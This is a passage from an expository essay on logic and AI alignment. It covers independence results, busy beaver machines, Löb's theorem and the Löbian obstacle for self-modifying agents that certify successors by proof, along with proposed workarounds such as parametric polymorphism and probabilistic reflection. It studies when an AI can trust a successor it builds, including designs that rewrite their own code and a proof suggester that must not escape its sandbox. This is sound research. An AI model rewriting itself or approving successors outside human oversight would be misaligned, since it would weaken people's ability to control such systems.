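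The principle mentions only numbers, sets and colours, but PA proves that it is equivalent to a statement about PA itself, that every Σ1 sentence provable in PA is true (an example of a *reflection principle*). The same equivalence holds for Goodstein's theorem, where one direction is easy to follow. PA proves that, for each n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from n ends. For any particular n, the claim that the sequence ends is Σ1. So if every Σ1 sentence that PA proves is true, every Goodstein sequence ends.

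A predecessor that uses PA to certify Σ1 claims already relies on the truth of the Σ1 sentences that PA proves. It therefore has as much reason to accept the Paris–Harrington principle and Goodstein's theorem as to trust those certificates, although it can't derive either statement from the axioms of PA. Cheng notes, however, that not every independent statement obtained by similar methods is equivalent to the Σ1 reflection principle for PA.

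Accounts usually present the Paris–Harrington principle as the first mathematical statement proved independent of PA. Kripke (2021), in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic*, credits Gentzen instead. More relevant here, he distinguishes statements that are unprovable because of a result that applies to every recursively axiomatised theory containing a little arithmetic from those, including the Paris–Harrington principle, that are unprovable because of a specific weakness in PA. The set theory ZFC easily proves both the principle and Goodstein's theorem, so a predecessor that reasons in ZFC can certify that the Goodstein successor shuts down.

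Theories stronger than PA also fail to prove some theorems that mathematicians care about. The Robertson–Seymour theorem, a central result of graph theory, implies that in any infinite sequence of finite graphs, some graph is a minor of a later one, meaning that one can obtain it from the later graph by deleting and contracting edges and deleting isolated points. Harvey Friedman, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour showed that a finite version of this theorem is unprovable in Π¹₁-CA₀, a theory far stronger than PA. The finite version is again a Π2 statement, and ZFC does prove it.

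### Safety claims that set theory cannot prove

Growth rates do not help identify unprovable safety claims, because a Π1 safety claim contains no "there is an m" and so defines no fast-growing function. The known examples of unprovable Π1 claims depend on consistency instead.

The simplest example is again a program that searches for a contradiction and commits a violation if it finds one, but this program searches the proofs of ZFC instead of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that the program is safe unless ZFC is inconsistent, in which case the program is unsafe. Almost every mathematician believes that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the program is safe.

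Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked how small such a program can be. They measured size by the number of states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Yedidia and Aaronson chose this model because a richer programming language could hide complexity inside its own commands. They built a machine with 7,910 states and two symbols that ZFC cannot prove to run for ever, assuming that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. Others have since found much smaller ones:

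| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The list comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that amateur and professional researchers in this area maintain. Except for the first, the machines search for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice and proves the same statements about which machines halt. The entry for the 215-state machine links to a file for Rocq, a proof checker. The claim about the 7,910-state machine is less secure because it relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof.

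The full instruction table of a 215-state machine with two symbols has only 430 entries. If e is the number of this machine, then P_e is the program that simulates it and commits a violation if it halts. If ZF is consistent, P_e is safe, but ZF cannot prove that P_e is safe.

The same unprovability appears in polynomial equations such as the one Poonen describes. Such equations exist because every Σ1 statement is equivalent to the claim that some polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a theorem whose proof Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. In 2012 Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed an equation that has a solution if and only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. A program that tries one set of whole numbers after another, and misbehaves if it finds a solution, is a further example of a safe program that ZFC cannot certify. Kripke reports a remark that people attributed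 to Gödel when others were celebrating the Paris–Harrington principle: "What could be more mathematical than a Diophantine equation?" (Diophantine equations are equations of this kind.)

Friedman has spent decades looking for examples that mathematicians would find natural. The statement behind the 7,910-state machine concerns graphs whose points are finite sets of fractions. The graphs are *order invariant*, meaning that whether two points are joined depends only on the relative order of the fractions in them. Friedman's statement is that every such graph contains a set of points, no two of them joined, with certain further properties. The statement also bounds how complicated this set needs to be, which leaves only finitely many candidates to check in each case and so makes the statement Π1. It does not refer to proofs or axioms, but according to Friedman it implies that ZFC is consistent.

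### How small an independent claim can be

The machines above show that 215 states are enough for independence from ZF. Researchers have used the *busy beaver* numbers to find a limit in the other direction. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting n-state, two-symbol machine can take when started on a blank tape. A theory that proved the value of BB(215) could also prove that the 215-state machine never halts, by proving that it is still running after BB(215) steps. So ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215).

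In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a computer has checked in full. The proof determines the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines, enough to cover all those with five states. The specialist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value.

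The method is relevant to certification because nearly all the automated procedures for showing that a machine never halts searched for invariants, like the one that proved the toy controller safe. Only 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so no feasible test would have revealed the pattern. Another needed almost 7,000 lines of formal proof. But every five-state machine that never halts has been proved not to halt, and BusyBeaverWiki notes that ZF is strong enough for all of these proofs. The smallest machine that ZF cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10).

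Open problems appear among machines with six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 essentially different machines remained on the main list of unsolved cases on 30 October 2026. The best known is Antihydra. Its halting depends on a sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, where an even x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd x by (3x − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far.

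If the numbers behaved like coin tosses, the probability that Antihydra ever halts would be below 10^(−224,000,000). But nobody has proved that it never halts, and its rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can mislead, since a bad model may give probability 1 of halting to a machine that provably never halts. Nobody has shown that the statement that Antihydra never halts is independent of ZF, or even of PA, so there may be a proof that no one has found.

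### Whether real safety claims resemble these

An engineer could reasonably object that no real specification involves Goodstein sequences or contradictions in set theory, and the evidence on independence largely supports this objection. Every known safety claim that ZFC cannot prove was built, or at least chosen, for its connection with consistency. Cheng also cites the logician Ulrich Kohlenbach's assessment that ordinary mathematics very rarely uses tools stronger than PA. Proving a claim such as "this buffer never overflows" usually requires far less than PA, and the five-state machines show that simple invariants can often certify even programs nobody designed.

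However, the lack of natural examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because logicians would have trouble recognising one. They usually show that ZFC cannot prove a Π1 claim by showing that the claim implies the consistency of ZFC or something closely related. The method of growth rates does not apply to such claims, and forcing, the standard technique for independence results in set theory, never changes the truth of a statement about natural numbers. If a safety claim about an ordinary program were independent of ZFC for some other reason, it would probably look like a hard open problem.

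The engineer's reply is also less convincing for claims that are hard to prove than for claims that are independent. Antihydra turned up in a list of all six-state Turing machines; nobody designed it to be hard. For a predecessor that needs a certificate now, a claim that no one can prove is as much of an obstacle as one that ZFC cannot prove. Ordinary software mostly avoids such cases because programmers write it to be understood. That protection is weaker for a successor that runs open-ended searches and acts on the results. Pérez-Acle's program is of this kind, since it misbehaves if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a search that a 25-state Turing machine can carry out. A successor that acts whenever it finds a proof that the action is acceptable is also of this kind, because its behaviour depends on which theorems its theory proves.

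## The Löbian obstacle

When a successor chooses its actions by searching for proofs, the natural invariant is that it takes only actions it has proved to be good. To use this invariant, the predecessor must also know that whatever the successor proves to be good is good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that a predecessor cannot prove this if it reasons in the same theory as its successor. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision rules allow it to build agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat.

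### An agent that acts on proofs

Fix a goal and a theory T that contains PA. For any action a, let Good(a) be the statement that taking a either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance. The agent takes an action a only after finding a proof of Good(a) in T. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing.

Building a successor is one of the actions open to the agent. Suppose that the candidate successor follows the same rule in the same theory T. The predecessor cannot go through the successor's future actions one by one, because a more capable successor will find proofs that the predecessor has not thought of (the starting point of Vingean reflection). It needs an argument that covers all of those actions at once, and there is an obvious one:

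1. The successor's code allows it to take an action b only if T proves Good(b).
2. If T proves Good(b), then Good(b) is true.
3. So every action the successor takes either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance, and building the successor is good.

T can prove the first line, which is a fact about a program's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second line is a blanket endorsement of proofs that nobody has seen yet. The predecessor's designers would accept it because they believe T is sound, and they probably relied on it when they decided that an agent of this kind was safe to build. But the predecessor acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove the endorsement in T.

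The predecessor does not need the endorsement for its ordinary actions. When it finds a proof of Good(a), its code makes it take a, without having to prove anything about the reliability of T. It needs the endorsement when the proof will be found by another agent, or by the predecessor itself at a later time.

### Reflection principles

Write □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that says "some number codes a proof of φ in T". It is a Σ1 sentence, since a program can check any given proof. The *reflection principle* for a single sentence φ, which logicians also call local reflection, is

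$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi.$$

If the successor had only ten possible actions, the predecessor could manage with ten statements of this form. A successor that can send any message or run any program has infinitely many, and for these the predecessor needs the *uniform* reflection principle, which covers all values of a variable in a formula φ(n):

$$\forall n\,\big(\Box\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)\big).$$

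The endorsement is the uniform principle for the formula Good(n), with a number for each action.

If a theory contains PA, no single sentence in its language expresses that all of its theorems are true. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Logicians therefore state full reflection as a scheme, with a separate axiom for each φ.

For the false sentence 0 = 1, the reflection scheme gives the instance "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." This is equivalent to Con(T), so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent T proves it. That alone might not obstruct the predecessor, which has no particular need for this instance when reasoning about actions. But Löb's theorem shows that the failure is much more general.

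### Löb's theorem

Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is in fact provable. Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and his proof established something more general. Let T be a recursively axiomatised theory that contains PA. For every sentence φ,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H, and therefore T proves H.

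The proof uses three facts about □, known as the *derivability conditions*:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and T can prove the outcome of any finite calculation. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 with the reasoning carried out inside T.

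The proof also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ":

$$T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi).$$

Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to their own code number gives such an L for every φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), by D2.
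4. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by D2 again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T proves □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. T proves L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. T proves □L, by D1.
10. T proves φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. The first six lines hold for every φ, true or false. If we take φ to be 0 = 1, the theorem says that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (There are also proofs of Löb's theorem that do without L.)

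If T proves a sentence φ, it also proves □φ → φ, since an implication with a provable conclusion is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, the converse also holds: if T proves □φ → φ, meaning that a proof of φ would be reliable, then T already proves φ.

### What the theorem blocks

One way to give the predecessor the endorsement it needs is to add that endorsement to the theory. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, observe that one can write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the uniform reflection principle for itself, for every formula. By Löb's theorem, this theory proves every statement. An agent that reasoned in it could find a proof of Good(a) for every action a, so it could approve any unsafe successor as easily as the safe one.

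The predecessor might instead hope that T proves the single principle it needs, the one for Good, without any new axioms. Suppose that it does:

$$T \vdash \forall b\,\big(\Box\mathsf{Good}(b) \rightarrow \mathsf{Good}(b)\big).$$

If T proved the sentence "every action is good", it would prove that each action is good, and by the supposition each action would then be good. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves the reflection principle for that sentence and, by Löb's theorem, the sentence itself. T can therefore prove that the successor's proofs are reliable only if it also proves that every possible action is good, including the worst. Requiring the successor to find a proof before acting then serves no purpose.

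The predecessor needs less than the endorsement to rule out one particular disaster. Let r be an action that T proves to be bad. The successor will not take r if T does not prove Good(r). But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so "T does not prove Good(r)" implies Con(T), and a consistent T cannot prove that statement. The predecessor therefore cannot prove even that the successor will refrain from r from the successor's rule alone.

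Restricting the successor to proofs of safety claims does not help. Suppose it acts only by running programs, and runs a program only after proving it safe. For such proofs the predecessor can rely on Con(T) instead of the soundness of T, but T does not prove Con(T) either.

The successor may still be perfectly safe. If T is sound, every action it takes is good, and anyone who believes that T is sound has a good argument for this. The predecessor can also prove that the successor will follow its rule, and it can check any single proof that the successor produces. In fact, for every particular number d and action b, T proves the statement

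$$\text{if } d \text{ codes a proof of } \mathsf{Good}(b), \text{ then } \mathsf{Good}(b).$$

If d does code such a proof, then T proves Good(b) by that proof. If it does not, T can verify that it does not. But T does not prove the generalisation to all d, much as PA proves that each individual Goodstein sequence ends but not that all of them do. The obstacle arises when the predecessor hands over control, and would not arise if the predecessor stayed in charge and checked each proof before the successor acted.

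The predecessor may also have other grounds for approval. For example, it may prove an invariant like the toy controller's, or prove that the successor's code contains no instruction that could carry out r. These proofs do not depend on which sentences are provable. The theorem prevents the predecessor from approving a successor on the ground that it acts only on proofs in T, which is the ground that would apply to any successor of this design.

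### Default actions and Gödel machines

The agent described so far has a goal that it either achieves or does not. Fallenstein and Soares, also at MIRI, found the same obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a default action for every observation and a clever but untrusted component, the *suggester*. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

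One advantage of this design is that the suggester can find its proofs by any method. Yudkowsky made the same point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), which records a discussion from October 2013, but he added that whatever produces the proofs must not be able to break out of its sandbox.

Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, whose default actions are at least as good as its own. The agent has to show that the successor's choices will be no worse than the successor's defaults. Each choice is either the default or an action that T proves is no worse than the default. To conclude from this proof that the action really is no worse, the agent needs uniform reflection again. By Löb's theorem, T supplies this only if it proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default, or in other words that the default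 policy is the worst one available.

An agent that keeps the same code still faces the problem. In this model, leaving itself unchanged means choosing an identical successor for the next moment, and the agent needs the same justification for that choice as for choosing any other successor.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects *Gödel machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. If a proposed successor uses the same theory T as the machine, the machine cannot prove that the successor's theory is consistent. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because carrying on means continuing to act on proofs in T. If T were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a proof that led it to take the best possible action,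 and the machine cannot rule this out without proving that T is consistent.

### Provers with limited proof length

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but real computers have limited time and memory. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016; journal version 2019) introduced a version for provers with limited resources. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for PA with one small extra axiom and have checked their version by computer.

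Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement that may mention the budget k. Suppose that for some number k₁

$$T \vdash \forall k > k_1\,\big(\Box_k\varphi[k] \rightarrow \varphi[k]\big).$$

Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof in T of at most k symbols. This conclusion is stronger than a simple copy of Löb's theorem would suggest, because it also bounds the length of the proof.

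The main application is to programs that read each other's source code before they play the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

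Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their budget is large enough, without an endless regress of proofs about each other's proofs. Let φ[k] be the statement that DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ[k] true. T can prove this implication from the code, for every k at once. By the bounded theorem, φ[k] then has a proof within the budget whenever k is large enough.

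So two programs that reason in the same theory can rely on each other without any general endorsement of that theory. This works because a proof that DupocBot cooperates causes it to cooperate. By contrast, a proof of Good(b) may cause a successor to take the action b, but it does not make b good. The predecessor therefore cannot derive the endorsement from the successor's code, as DupocBot can derive the statement about its copy from the copy's code.

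Self-fulfilling proofs can also defeat a designer's intentions. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They show that for large budgets this program always defects, even against an opponent that always cooperates. Finding the proof makes the program defect, so the condition "if I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true. The theory is sound and the proof is correct, but the specialists who designed the program, Critch and two co-authors, had written in 2022 that it would cooperate with such an opponent.

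If proofs are limited to a fixed length of k symbols, T does prove □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ. Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, and T can verify whether each one is a proof of φ. The implication follows in either case, because T proves φ if one of the strings is a proof and proves that □ₖφ is false if none is. A predecessor can therefore, in principle, endorse every proof of at most k symbols that a successor might find for a particular sentence.

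The difficulty is now the length of the predecessor's own proof. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^1301 strings of 1,000 symbols, so the predecessor cannot check every one. Much shorter proofs sometimes exist. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that for theories such as PA, the length of the shortest proof that no proof of k symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction grows only polynomially with k.

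How closely the two budgets can match remains partly open. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on questions about proof length. In one of those nine, a program's search can succeed only if the theory proves, in slightly more than k symbols, that no proof of slightly fewer than k symbols ends in a contradiction.

The bounded theorem also limits any single argument meant to cover all budgets. If T proved the endorsement for successors of every budget at once, then for all sufficiently large budgets the endorsed claims would already have proofs within the budget. The endorsement therefore could not cover a claim that is false for arbitrarily large k unless T had false theorems.

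Most of the work of making this rigorous went into the bounded counterpart of D3. Critch assumed that T can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem that bounds the second proof's length by a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies the step only to proofs far shorter than k. The theorem accounts for about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their formalisation of the theory.

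### Systems that do not act only on proofs

One objection is that nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs. In the conversation Open Philanthropy published, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that reflection was a widely acknowledged problem in AI, and he argued against relying entirely on theorem-proving. He suggested that a system could use components that supply no proofs, as long as it did not simply accept their output. Even for a Mars rover, he said, engineers rely heavily on the assumption that disturbances will stay within certain limits.

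Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees only under the conditions they cover. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, the next draw from the same barrel probably will too. This reasoning does not extend from trials in a simulation to the first use in the real world, because the conditions differ, and an error in a self-modification can change a system's purpose permanently. He would have accepted a 99.999 per cent probability that a system was safe, but he did not believe that testing could establish even 90 per cent.

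This is a reason to want more than tests, but it does not show that proofs will be available. The Löbian obstacle will not stop developers from building a successor as long as they approve new systems using test suites, reward models and reviewers. It applies if they, or their systems, demand a proof.

Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning by formal logic "not a realistic assumption", at least for the physical world. They study it partly because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a future version. They also expect similar problems in systems that do not use proofs, and they illustrate this with the *procrastination paradox*.

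An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and does not care when. It can press the button now, or it can wait, in which case it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every future version of the agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

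An agent with the blanket endorsement can turn this reasoning into a formal proof, but an agent that uses ZFC cannot, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. In this example the obstacle prevents a real mistake, so any proposal for removing the obstacle must avoid reintroducing that mistake. At least one proposal has failed to do so. Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to get round the Löbian obstacle, but it is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

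The paradox extends beyond formal proofs, since it requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning and be indifferent to delay. With a deadline, the last version of the agent would have to press the button, because it could not leave the task to a later one. Unlike a safety claim, the claim that some version will eventually press the button is Σ1, so the agent never sees evidence that its policy has failed.

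Löb's theorem itself has a narrower range. It does not apply to a predecessor that gives its successor's conclusions a 99 per cent chance of being right, because such a predecessor does not assert □φ → φ. But it can apply to agents that were not built as theorem-provers. Suppose a neural network treats certain statements as beyond doubt, that these include the axioms of PA and all their consequences, and that "the network treats φ as beyond doubt" satisfies the three derivability conditions. Then Löb's proof applies to the network too, provided the network can form the sentence L, and the network cannot treat its own reliability as beyond doubt without treating every statement that way.

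## Vingean reflection

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) defines the term as reliable reasoning about a successor too capable for its predecessor to foresee its particular actions. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who held that an author cannot portray in detail a character much more intelligent than the author. *New report* (2015), the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the corresponding rule for agents the *Vingean principle*. An agent cannot foresee everything a smarter successor will do, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly.

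Arbital's article *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play or how Kasparov would answer them, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded that it would try to win and would be good at it. Working out every move by hand would have been a slow way of running the program, and it would have covered only the games they worked through.

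The Vingean principle is a requirement on how a predecessor reasons, and nobody has proved it as an impossibility theorem. Taken literally, it has exceptions: a weak player can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and a predecessor with enough time could simulate a clever successor that runs quickly. Fallenstein and Soares use the principle to choose between formal models. A model in which the predecessor foresees everything its successor does makes it too easy for the predecessor to trust the successor, and results about such a model may not apply to successors that are more capable than their predecessors. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, has this defect. In its textbook form, the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including the output of any program whose code and input it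 knows.

The principle also applies to an agent that does not modify its own code. In an example from Arbital, a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute cannot predict what it will think, but it should stop if it expects the extra thinking to be aimed at losing.

### From known actions to universal claims

In work on tiling agents, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the principle as a rule about formulas, requiring that the successor's observations, internal states and actions appear only inside quantifiers. The predecessor may use the statement "whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is good", but may not rely on knowing that the successor will take action b₁ and then b₂.

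This rule turns finite checks into universal claims. If the predecessor knew that the successor would take ten particular actions, and a program could tell whether an action is good, it could check all ten and be done. Without that knowledge it has to prove

$$\forall x\,\forall s\,\forall b\,\big(\mathsf{Act}(S,x,s,b) \rightarrow \mathsf{Good}(b)\big),$$

where Act(S, x, s, b) means that the successor S, on input x, takes action b at step s. A program can decide Act by running S for s steps. The logical form of the whole claim therefore depends on Good:

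| What makes an action good | Example | Form of the claim about the successor |
|---|---|---|
| It passes a finite check | The message contains no password | Π1 |
| Every number passes a finite check | The program it starts never commits a violation | Π1 |
| Some number passes a finite check | The program it starts eventually returns an answer | Π2 |

A predecessor can sometimes prove a universal safety claim about its successor without trusting the successor's reasoning. The toy controllers replaced one another forever, each changing its counter by a larger even number, and they satisfied the rule because one invariant covered all their actions. The Löbian obstacle blocks the most direct route, in which the predecessor argues that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true. The proposals below weaken the second premise or replace proof with something else.

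### Safety for an unknown number of steps

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's, but then the theories can run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* includes another method, *parametric polymorphism*, in which predecessor and successor use the same theory. The core of it goes as follows. Add to PA a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number, and for every formula φ add the axiom

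$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \forall b\,\big(\Box\varphi(b,\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(b,\kappa-1)\big).$$

Call the result T_κ, and let □ stand for provability in T_κ itself. The axiom is slightly weaker than the endorsement that Löb's theorem rules out, because when T_κ proves a statement about κ, the axiom implies only that the statement holds for κ − 1.

The agent now takes an action only after T_κ proves that the action leads to no violation within κ steps. Suppose that it is considering a successor with the same rule and that the handover takes one harmless step.

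1. The successor's code allows it to take b only if T_κ proves that b is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that every such b is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Adding the step for the handover, building the successor is safe for κ steps.
4. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which a violation could occur.

T_κ proves that building the successor is safe for κ steps, so the predecessor can approve it. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the theory does not get weaker from one generation to the next.

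The axioms are also all true whichever whole number κ stands for, by induction. They are true when κ stands for 0, because then the condition κ > 0 fails. If they are all true when κ stands for n, then whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of n, which is what the new axioms require when κ stands for n + 1. So if T_κ proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for n steps for every n, and therefore for ever.

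But the agent cannot reach the last conclusion itself; only its designers can. T_κ does not even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it did, the axiom for the false sentence 0 = 1 would give a proof that T_κ is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A commenter on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post about a later variant, stresses that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always tile. However, the agent approves its successor based on a guarantee that, as far as it can prove, may cover no steps at all. Likewise, if the successor proves an ordinary mathematical theorem that does not mention κ, the predecessor can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ is greater than 0.

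Even if the predecessor avoids Löb's theorem, it must still prove a good deal about the world. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, it needs the probability of each observation the successor might make, and the expected utility if interference stops the successor from acting on its observations at all. It must then show that the successor's default actions are good enough. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments with a particular causal structure. These agents are "meliorizers", which look for improvements on a default policy rather than for the best policy.

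### The procrastination paradox

A predecessor can also trust its successor too much. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that wants a button pressed keeps leaving the job to its next version, and no version presses it. Fallenstein and Soares formalize this as a proof about an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action is no worse than the default of pressing the button, which is worth 1. The value of waiting is defined as the value of whatever the agent does at the next step.

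If the theory implies that whatever it proves is true, the agent can prove that its next choice will be worth at least 1, because that choice is either the default or an action proved to be no worse. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1, so the agent waits. The same proof is available at every later step. The proof does not require an actual press, because the value of waiting is defined as the value of the next choice, which is again to wait.

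Löb's theorem already rules out a theory that endorses itself in this way. Using a different theory for each version, so that every theory endorses only the next one, does not solve the problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that if T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on are theories that extend PA, and each proves that the next is sound, then none of them is sound.

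The button gives a short proof, if one program lists the axioms of all the theories. Let version i press the button unless T_{i+1} proves that some later version will press it. (Gödel's method for self-referring sentences makes this circular definition legitimate.)

1. T_i proves that either version i presses the button or T_{i+1} proves that a later version will.
2. Since T_i proves that T_{i+1} is sound, it concludes that version i or a later one presses the button.
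3. The same goes for T_{i+1}, so T_{i+1} proves that some version after i presses the button.
4. By the rule for pressing, version i therefore does not press it.

This holds for every i, so the button stays unpressed, although every theory in the series proves that someone will press it. The theories may still be consistent, but then they are true only in *nonstandard models*, which obey the axioms and contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In these models, someone presses the button at one of the extra numbers.

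The theories wrongly prove that some version will press the button, a claim more complex than a safety claim. If each theory endorses only the next one's Π1 theorems, the argument fails, and Fallenstein and Soares report that infinite series of sound theories with this limited trust exist. A designer therefore has reason to limit a predecessor's trust to the kind of claim it needs, since broader trust can permit endless delay, as in the button example.

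### Probabilities instead of proofs

Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, tried to give a reasoner knowledge of its own beliefs without a contradiction. Their reasoner assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence, including sentences about P. They proved that P can be coherent and can also satisfy the following principle for all sentences φ and all fractions a and b:

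$$a < P(\varphi) < b \ \Longrightarrow\ P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

A sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is less than ½" shows why the strict inequalities are essential. If P(G) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½. The reasoner knows its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly. It is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower open interval containing ½, but it assigns a probability of only ½ to P(G) being below ½.

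This sacrifice achieves consistency but does not produce a usable agent. P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory and 0 to every refutable sentence, and no program can compute such an assignment. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, cautions that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a version that a computer could run and a worked-out account of a self-modifying agent that uses that version.

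*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, later presented a computable approach. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it computes more. Its probabilities act as prices in a market where simple programs trade bets on the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and they construct an algorithm that meets this condition.

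From the condition alone they derive a form of trust in later beliefs. Write P_n(φ) for the probability of φ on day n and E_n for the expected value on that day. Let f(n) be a later day, and let φ_n and p_n be a sentence and a probability threshold for each n, all given by efficient rules. Then

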